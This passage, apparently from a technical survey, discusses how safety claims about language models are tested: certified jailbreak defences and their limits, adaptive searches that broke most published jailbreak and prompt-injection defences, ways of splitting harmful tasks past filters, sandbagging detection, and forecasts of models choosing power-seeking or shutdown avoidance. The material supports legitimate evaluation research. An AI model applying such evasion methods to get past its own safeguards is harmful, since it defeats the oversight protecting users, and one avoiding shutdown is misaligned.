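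The paper reports an average R of 14.6 against GCG when the model sees 70% of the tokens, but its proof doesn't support this. A single token changed by the attacker appears in 70% of the selections. In the worst case it changes the model's decision each time, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The proof requires the majority's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a selection contains none of the changed tokens. With one changed token and 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points, which is impossible. The theorem as stated requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1.

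The proof can cover at most about six changes when the model sees 10% of the tokens. The model scored 34.2% on MMLU at that setting, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens. The method may still be a good defence in practice, since GCG's measured success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But that result comes from testing one attack, so it doesn't limit what other prompts can do.

### Harm that the check does not recognise

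All these certificates depend on some test of what counts as harmful or off-topic, and an attacker can look for harmful outputs that the test misses. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee for a harmful request that its filter doesn't flag. SmoothLLM's judge may miss dangerous instructions written as a story or in code. An attacker can also split a dangerous task into individually harmless questions and combine the answers.

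VALID partly protects against rewording because it doesn't rely on a list of harmful phrases. Its guide model gives a low probability to anything unlike its training material. If the system is for medical questions, that should include tax advice written in verse or in a cipher. To get past the check, an attacker has to make the answer resemble permitted text or surround it with enough permitted text. Splitting a request for tax fraud instructions into ten innocent questions about tax doesn't necessarily help either, because all ten answers are still off-topic for a medical chatbot.

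This reply is weaker when the harmful content is close to the permitted subject. A medical guide model has to accept text about drug doses, and Emde and colleagues say that a small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also can't tell whether an answer fits the question. In their example, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that would be a good answer to a question about tax returns.

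The reply mostly fails for a general assistant. The permitted material would include chemistry, medicine, programming and fiction, so a guide model trained on it would give many harmful answers a fairly high probability. It would also accept most of the harmless parts of a dangerous task, because users are supposed to have access to them. Ruling out the combination would require testing whole conversations, and even that would miss someone who split the task across several accounts.

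### The system and the model inside it

With VALID, an evaluator may claim that, on any single request, no prompt makes the system return any particular answer on a given list with probability above one in 100,000. This upper bound doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or computing power. With erase-and-check, the evaluator could claim that the system rejects every harmful prompt on a given list, both as written and with up to 20 extra tokens at the end. A claim based on SmoothLLM also has to name the attacks that testers used to estimate how often altered copies fail.

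The VALID certificate still holds after the developer retrains the main model, whereas a proof based on that model's weights generally does not. The cap depends only on the guide model, the threshold and the number of attempts, so the developer can even replace the main model, as long as the system uses the new model's probabilities in the check.

The certificate no longer holds if the weights become public. Anyone who has them can run the main model without the guide model, and the caps don't apply to what it then writes. The same is true if customers or employees can reach the main model without going through the check.

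## Searching for a prompt that succeeds

No known certificate rules out much for a general-purpose chatbot, so evaluators mostly look for a prompt that breaks the limit they want to prove. A person or a program proposes prompts, runs the model on them, scores how close each answer comes to the target behaviour, and uses the scores to propose better prompts. If the search fails, that is only weak evidence that no such prompt exists until somebody has measured how reliably the search finds one when it does exist.

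### Searching for single tokens

Bhargava and colleagues used a search to measure how much of the reachable set short prompts cover. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, as the imposed text and chose a target for the next token. Their program then looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's top choice. It started with one-token prompts and moved to longer ones only when the shorter ones failed. They ran it on three open models from 2023, whose names give their size in billions of weights:

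| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's own 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's ranking, from likeliest to least likely | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is based on 5,000 pairs of passage and target for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second is based on 1,875 pairs from only 25 passages for each smaller model, and 750 pairs from only 10 passages for Falcon-40b. The third is based on 616 pairs.

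Each success gives a lower bound, but a failed search doesn't show that a target is unreachable. The program found no prompt for 330 of the 616 evenly drawn targets. Bhargava and colleagues call these targets "unreachable" at one point, but they say elsewhere that such experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Their program's own message, "Failed to establish reachability", is the accurate description. With the settings they report, the program scored roughly 300,000 prompts for each failed target, while Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens.

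Only for one-token prompts did the program score the whole vocabulary, so only there does a failure come close to a proof. (Even there it kept just the prompt that gave the target its highest probability. A different prompt might give the target a lower probability and still rank it first.)

The results also suggest that the search stopped too early. For the targets in the first two rows, the share the program missed fell by roughly the same factor with each token added to the prompt, and Bhargava and colleagues report no levelling off by ten tokens. Longer prompts also came with more searching, so we can't tell from the curve which of the two helped. Either way, a larger budget would probably have turned some of the failures into successes.

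Some of the 330 targets may be unreachable, because an even draw picks many rare fragments. The linear programme that Grivas and colleagues used could prove that a particular fragment can never rank first. Without such a proof, all 330 should be labelled "not found".

Among the targets that the program reached, prompt length was almost unrelated to how the model had ranked the token beforehand, so the targets it missed were not necessarily the least likely ones.

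These searches tried to elicit a single token from models without a product's safeguards. More recent searches mostly try to elicit whole harmful answers or actions from systems with defenses.

### Searches that adapt to the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect prompts that worked on earlier models and count how many still work. This measures whether the defence stops those prompts, which its designers often had in mind when they built it. An adaptive search instead changes the prompts it tries in response to the defence.

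Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive searches against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The searches succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email so that someone else's model follows them. The researchers chose the search method that seemed most promising for each defence and checked the successes by hand.

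A year later, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found similar results for models that operate web pages. Adaptive attacks compromised two agents, each tested with ten or eleven defences, about 92% of the time on average. The table gives attack success rates from Nasr and colleagues (first two rows) and from the web benchmark (remaining rows). The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

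| Defence | Attacks fixed in advance | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The defences that looked best under fixed attacks lost the most. DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, performed poorly from the start and hardly changed. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would have ranked these defences almost backwards. Zhan and colleagues had already broken eight defences against prompt injection in 2025, with an attack success rate above 50% for each, according to a summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

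Some of these searches had information that a real attacker usually lacks. Against several of the filters, for example, Nasr and colleagues gave the search the filter's confidence score. Knowing more about the defence helped only a little in their tests of MELON, which runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. A search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time, and one given full details succeeded 95% of the time. Details of a defence also tend to leak, so security researchers normally assume that the attacker has them.

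Sometimes a defence fails even though the attacker has not adapted to it. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks, all in fluent ordinary language, on six open models behind six defences. Two of the defences were SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. The proofs behind their certificates are sound, but they assume that an attack consists of fragile or removable text, so they did not apply to these prompts. Erasing more tokens did not change the attacks' success rate, and SmoothLLM's random typing errors raised it in some tests. A filter that looks for statistically odd text flagged none of 3,000 records.

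### How sensitive the search is

When an adaptive search fails, the evaluator needs to know how often the same search would have found a working prompt if one existed. The direct way to learn this is to plant targets and measure how often the search finds them.

For the doctor's telephone number, an evaluator could train a copy of the model on the numbers of a hundred invented doctors, train it to withhold them, and count how many numbers the search recovers. Let d be the share it recovers and p the probability, before the search, that some permitted prompt gets the real number out. If the search for the real number then fails, the probability becomes

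p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that a working prompt exists and the search misses it, and the denominator is the total chance that the search fails. If p is 50% and a search that recovers 90 of the hundred planted numbers fails, the probability that a working prompt exists drops to about 9%. If the search recovers only ten, the probability drops only to 47%, so its failure is only weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

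This calculation assumes that the real target is as easy to find as the planted ones. Planted numbers may be easier to find, because the evaluator has just trained the model on them, while the real number may have appeared once among trillions of words. The UK AI Security Institute also used planted behaviour to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in an auditing game where testers had to find what others had hidden. Evaluators can test elicitation methods in a similar way with password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

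A simpler check is to switch the defence off and see whether the attack then works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for the best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. With blocking turned off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks. The model solved 83.6% with neither the jailbreak nor blocking, so the attack hardly impaired the model, and the test could detect a successful attack. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on 0%.

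This check makes the 0% good evidence that OpenAI stopped that attack, but the figure is much weaker evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI had used the earlier result to guide its fixes. OpenAI's automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI processor). Yet in every round of testing that OpenAI describes, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, and AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

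The evaluator should also plot success against effort. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the result reflects the size of the budget more than the system's limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots results this way. It counts the model as having resisted a budget of n attempts only if none of them got harmful help. A single average success rate would hide how quickly a persistent attacker succeeds.

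A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may mean only that one method has run out of ideas. On a selected set of cases, the automated search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition together succeeded every time. If the automated curve had levelled off at 69%, an evaluator with no human testers could have taken that for the system's limit. (The comparison flatters the humans somewhat. More than 500 people took part, and a case counted as broken if any of them broke it.)

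The evaluator needs several unrelated search methods. If three methods each miss 30% of the prompts that could be found, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 2.7%. If they share a blind spot, such as never trying a long conversation, they may still miss close to 30%. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low attack success rates against its defence, including under a search that adapted to it. But it used only one adaptive method and kept only the five best attack templates from each run, so the result is weak evidence of what a different kind of search would find.

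A developer who trains a model on the output of an attacking program should also expect that program to do badly against the model afterwards. For this reason, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It calls the model's good results promising evidence that the resistance generalises. That seems fair, although attackers from the same company may still use similar methods. Fixed sets also favour newer models when attackers developed the prompts against older ones, as OpenAI says they did for the fixed tests in the system card. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were also developed against older models, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

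Finally, the scoring can be wrong in either direction. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models that judge answers automatically can be fooled, so a search may report false successes. People also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Readers can't tell what this rules out without knowing how Anthropic defines "critical".

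### What expert hours measure

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, many now report how long it took. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In 2026, according to Digital Today, AISI's testers took about six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew dangerous responses to every malicious prompt they had prepared.

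Progress is uneven. Xander Davies of AISI, in a talk summarised as *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), put the time needed to find a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In AISI's data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concludes that how strong safeguards are depends mostly on how much developers invest in them.

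These figures measure the effort needed to find a prompt that works, and they put no upper limit on the model's abilities. In the GPT-5.6 test, the model was already known to be able to do the security tasks, because it did them when nothing blocked it. The search tested how hard it was to get at that ability. Likewise, "Experts found no universal jailbreak in H hours" describes what those experts achieved with their methods and access, and leaves open whether a working prompt exists. OpenAI says in both system cards that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and that the aim is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

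A lower bound on the effort needed to find a successful prompt can still be useful. Seven hours of expert work would put off most casual users, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. The attempts may also expose an attacker, since OpenAI reviews and sometimes suspends accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help. AISI says that even imperfect safeguards can delay misuse while society prepares for it. But at $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, which an organised group could easily afford.

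It is hard to estimate how long an ordinary attacker would need from the hours that experts took. AISI's testers could see the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and live labels from its classifiers. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI also gave them versions of its models with certain guardrails removed and let them switch off parts of the defence. An outsider with the same skill but without this access would presumably take longer. But AISI's testers are a small team, while a popular product has many users, and only one of them has to succeed.

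The first success can also make every later one quick. In AISI's comparison, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, whereas the 7-hour figure included developing a new attack. If somebody published the new attack before the developer fixed it, the next person might need only minutes. An evaluator who reports only the time needed to discover an attack, and not the time needed to reuse it, therefore overstates the protection.

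### How a claim about effort ages

Unlike a proof about fixed weights, a claim about how much effort it takes to find a successful prompt weakens as search methods improve. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that automated methods could not yet fully replace human experts in evaluations. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates in expert hours become less informative once a program can do part of that work.

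Computing time isn't a stable unit either. OpenAI says that more efficient attacking programs let it test more effectively with the same amount of computation. If their efficiency doubled every six months, a search that took 700,000 GPU-hours in July 2026 would take 175,000 a year later. Even figures from the same company may not be comparable. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, but this covers one part of the search and counts only the computation used by the model under attack. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI searched less for Astra than for GPT-5.6.

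Evaluators can measure how outdated old search results have become by running new search methods on the same systems. If a new program quickly finds a jailbreak that an older one missed after a long search, the older program's other failed searches are also weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists, including those on systems that nobody has retested.

The developer of a hosted model can counter this decline by fixing weaknesses and adding safeguards, so the effort needed may rise as well as fall. A claim about a hosted system therefore has to specify the model, the version of the safeguards and the date. With open weights, the developer can't repair copies already downloaded, so the effort needed to misuse them can only fall.

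## Turning repeated trials into a probability

In a search, each new prompt depends on earlier results, so the search's failures do not directly give a probability. An evaluator who instead draws prompts at random from a fixed source can estimate one with ordinary statistics. The estimate applies to prompts from that source, which may look nothing like the ones an attacker would write.

### The limit set by a run of failures

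Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the doctor's telephone number n times and never gets it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above this limit, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

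This is an upper bound, and computing it requires neither the weights nor a theory of how the model works, but it tightens slowly as trials accumulate. The earlier claim about the doctor's number was that no prompt has a success probability above one in ten million. Supporting that for a single prompt takes about 30 million trials with no successes, or five weeks of testing at ten answers a second, and the resulting bound applies only to that prompt.

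If the evaluator draws a new prompt for each attempt, the limit applies to the average success rate across the distribution of prompts. An average of 0.1% could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand attempts, or that one prompt in a thousand works every time. The second case is more dangerous, because anyone who finds such a prompt can publish it.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a program produces 3,000 prompts by lightly rewording ten templates, and the rewording doesn't affect how the model responds. The evaluator then has only ten independent failures, so up to 26% of the templates the program could have used might still work.

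### Sampling every common outcome

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, extend this calculation to several outcomes at once. Suppose a fixed rule sorts the model's answers into N classes, such as safe and unsafe. Their theorem gives the number of samples m that an evaluator needs in order to see, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class whose own probability is at least p:

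m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If a class has probability at least p, the chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such classes is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With a single class and δ at 5%, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule.

With two classes, a threshold p of 1% and 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 368 samples. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raises this to about 3.7 million. The number of classes matters much less, because the required number of samples grows only logarithmically with it. At a threshold of 1%, a hundred classes require 757 samples.

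Both logarithms must have the same base. One example in the paper gives 2,204 as the required number of samples for eight classes and a threshold of 0.1%, apparently because it combines a base-10 logarithm with a natural one. With matching bases, the formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the theorem guarantees a confidence of about 12% instead of 95%.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three open models with three to four billion weights each. In the main test, a simulated user asked for a story with a particular degree of formality, told the model how far off its answer was, and let it try again, for a total of five turns. The researchers set p at 5% and counted a level of formality as controllable if the model reached it from at least 90% of opening texts. With plain requests, none of the models covered the whole scale. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and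 Gemma3-4B covered all of it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

Results varied widely between tasks. With five examples, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the requested range of average word lengths, while Qwen3-4B covered only 7%. But when asked for an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B complied perfectly and Gemma3-4B did not qualify as controllable.

Gemma3-4B can write both odd and even numbers. Its result comes from one set of request templates, and a better-worded request might have worked from every opening. Cheng and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't transfer to a different source of prompts. They also write that a target missing from the samples is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, which is too strong unless "unreachable" means "less likely than p when prompts come from this source".

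The guarantee does not cover the rare outcomes that an attacker looks for. If one prompt in a million from the source makes the model give the doctor's number, 368 samples will include no such prompt more than 99.9% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also combine results across opening texts in a way that suits engineers better than safety evaluators. They keep only the outcomes that the model reaches from nearly every opening, since an engineer wants control that works regardless of the opening. A safety evaluator would have to keep every outcome reached from any opening, because even one dangerous conversation can cause harm.

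### Forecasting the best prompt out of many

A prompt that fails once may have a 10% chance of working next time, or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly Anthropic researchers, therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability instead of recording one success or failure (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). If the target is a fixed sentence, this takes no sampling. The model computes a probability for each token in the sentence, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. An evaluator could use this method to compute the chance that a prompt leads straight to the doctor's ten digits, even if that chance were one in a trillion.

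The method then uses the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to predict how well the best prompt in a much larger collection would work. Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, predicts that in many cases the highest scores follow a straight line:

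log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The highest score among n prompts should be about the score on the line where the share is 1/n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the type of distribution for which the line is straight.

For example, suppose the best prompt in a hundred typically has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the best in a thousand has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 460 attempts and the best of 100,000 about once in 60, so a behaviour that never appeared in the original test would be fairly easy to get.

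To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four models were to answer each prompt with a particular sentence of instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

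The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion may not matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but mistaking 10% for 0.1% would.

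A fixed sentence also leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The same measurements can forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds when the model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to work. With 500,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, at least one success is more than 99% likely. A developer who blocks only the prompts that work reliably would miss this risk.

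Ordinary use can produce rare failures too. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for harmless products, such as sales or medical assistants, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it acts.

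Widely used products receive billions of requests, far more than the 90,000 in these tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such numbers with only slightly more extrapolation, but the forecast would then depend heavily on the slope of a line fitted to only ten points.

 

Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps. The best of a billion prompts works 45% of the time if the exponent shrinks by a third at each step, and 3% of the time if it shrinks by 15%. The method also provides no margin of error, which an evaluator needs before treating a forecast as a safety limit.

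### Forecasting an attacker who keeps trying

An attacker may also repeat one kind of attack on the same request until it works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that forecasts the attack success rate for this case. Each attempt generates a new version of the attack, a new answer and a new verdict from a judge program. Every attempt on a given request has the same success probability θ, but θ differs between requests.

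SABER assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N. When N is large, this gives

attack success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β but not on N. The number α reflects how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If there are many, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. An evaluator who has already measured the success rate after n attempts can eliminate C:

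share surviving N attempts ≈ share surviving n attempts × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after 100 attempts each, and the fitted α is 0.4. The surviving share is 70%. Going to 10,000 attempts multiplies it by (1/100)^0.4, or 0.158, which leaves 11%. The forecast success rate is therefore about 89%. (The exact Beta formula gives about 86%, because the approximation is accurate only when the number of attempts is much larger than β, which is about 70 in this example.)

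A request with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 3%, and even a rate of one in a thousand makes success almost certain within 10,000 attempts. The obvious alternative, treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate, would count such a request as impossible, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts would stay at 30%.

Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They combined three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. SABER's forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the face-value method. Its largest error was about six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate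 was 88.6%.

The experiments also show that the success rate for one attempt is a poor way to rank attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly scrambling the letters of a request did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack strings, but was ahead by the fifteenth. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would have prioritized defending against ADV-LLM over scrambling.

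Many attempts also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports a success once in 10,000 answers, about 63% of perfectly safe requests will appear broken after 10,000 attempts. Even at 1,000 attempts, scrambling succeeded on 97.6% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

### Why these forecasts are not upper bounds

A Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The method therefore can't provide evidence that a request is impossible. Feng and colleagues recognise that filters or hard refusals may make some requests unbreakable. They offer an extended formula in which a share π of requests never succeeds and the success rate levels off at 1 − π.

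π is hard to estimate from a small test because, after 100 failures, a request that can never succeed looks the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. In the worked example, the true success rate after 10,000 attempts could be well below 89% if many of the surviving requests are unbreakable.

In the main experiment, SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in only two, so ignoring unbreakable requests did not make the forecast cautious. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that underestimates are more common than overestimates and leave the cause to future work. The Beta distribution passed their statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve cases, so it is a reasonable approximation but does not always fit.

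The more serious problem is that an attacker can change the attack. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and SABER assumes that every attempt uses the same attacking program. Neither forecast applies when an attacker reads the model's refusals and tries something new, or copies a working prompt from the internet. So even a forecast with a perfectly calculated margin of error would not bound what an adaptive attacker can make the model do.

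These methods are more useful for risks that come from scale. For example, a developer may want to know whether a failure that was absent from a trial with 1,000 users will appear among a million similar users. Because the users are similar, past requests are a fair guide to future ones, and the developer can check the forecast as usage grows.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some events are so rare that a realistic number of samples contains none of them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate their probabilities on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs of a fixed kind, such as strings of English words or Python code, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token first. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities,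 and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Importance sampling draws the inputs that trigger a token more often than the original source would, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose these inputs make up one in ten million of the original source. The evaluator builds a new source in which they make up one in ten, a millionfold increase, and counts each success as a millionth of a success. If 100 of 1,000 draws succeed, the estimate is 100 millionths divided by 1,000, or one in ten million, which matches the original rate.

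The hard part of importance sampling is building the new source of inputs. If a search is used to build it, the estimate can miss whatever the search misses. For example, one of Wu and Hilton's two versions adapts the GCG attack. If that search never finds a triggering input, the estimate is zero, however likely the event is.

Their other approach is meant to avoid searching. It records the model's final vector for each of the 65,536 inputs and splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then joins every first part to every second part, making about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counts how many would put the target token first. The result is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

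Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain sampling and that importance sampling gave the best estimates. They remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because an event's probability can be easy to estimate even when an input that causes it is almost impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but a random input clearly has about a one in 2^256 chance of producing it.

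In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and inputs again. They pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the method that recombines vectors tended to overestimate probabilities.

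Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one vector in ten passes a first threshold, and one in ten of those passes a second, nine such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. The program starts with a population of typical final vectors and keeps those in which the target token is closest to ranking first. It copies these vectors, shifts the copies slightly while keeping them plausible, and repeats the process until the token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step.

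When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining vectors scored best because it tended to overestimate. For setting a safety limit, the second scoring is probably better, since an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance.

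Both methods that work on vectors may also count vectors that no text can produce. Mishra and colleagues showed that steering can give a model activations that no prompt can create. A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that a triggering prompt exists.

All these tests concern single tokens, greedy decoding and very small models. Two other papers study whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They use activation steering to make a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. They report that this takes far fewer samples than the plain method. The estimate could still be too low if the steered copy rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. *Rare Event Analysis of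 Large Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly changes complete answers and favours those with more extreme scores on some measure, which requires generating a great deal of text.

Even an exact probability for random inputs would not limit what a prompter could make the model do by choosing the input. A password-locked model, for example, would almost never show its hidden ability on random text.

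### The claim each method supports

The table gives an example of a claim that each method could support if its assumptions hold.

| Method | Kind of result | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A run of failures | Upper bound on an average | With 95% confidence, prompts from this source succeed at most 0.1% of the time |
| Cheng and colleagues | Upper bound for each class of answer | With 95% confidence, any class of answer missing from the 368 samples has a probability below 1% for this source |
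| Jones and colleagues | Forecast | The best of 90,000 prompts from this source will probably work about once in 60 attempts, though the true rate could be more than ten times higher |
| Feng and colleagues | Forecast | Repeating this attack 10,000 times per request will probably succeed on almost 90% of such requests |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Estimate | This token ranks first for about one in 100 million random inputs of this kind |

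To check whether the source of prompts is a fair stand-in for an attacker, an evaluator can also run an adaptive search. Suppose the forecast is that the best of 90,000 prompts will work once in 60 attempts, but a search of 5,000 prompts finds one that works more than half the time. The forecast may still be right for ordinary users, but the evaluator should not use it to describe attackers. If the search finds nothing better than the forecast, this is modest evidence that the source is adequate.

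## Training the model in place of searching for the best prompt

A search for prompts can always miss one that works. An evaluator with access to the weights can instead train the model to do the task and then test it. A prompt influences the network only through its input, while fine-tuning can adjust every weight. So if training on good examples of a task doesn't make the model do it well, a prompt seems unlikely to. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this with how safety engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

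This reasoning supports an upper bound on prompting only if training really is the heavier load.

### What training can miss

Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, because the vectors that represent its tokens are among those a prompter could choose. On any test, the score of the best soft prompt of n vectors is therefore an upper bound on the score of every text prompt of n tokens. But training may not find the best soft prompt, so an untried text prompt could still score higher than the one it finds.

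Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using trained soft prompts as a measuring tool. The method trains one soft prompt for a whole task and counts how many vectors it needs before adding more stops helping. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model already does. The smallest model tested, with 70 million weights, was very bad at repeating a token indefinitely without a prompt. One trained vector removed about 90% of the error, and four removed nearly all of it.

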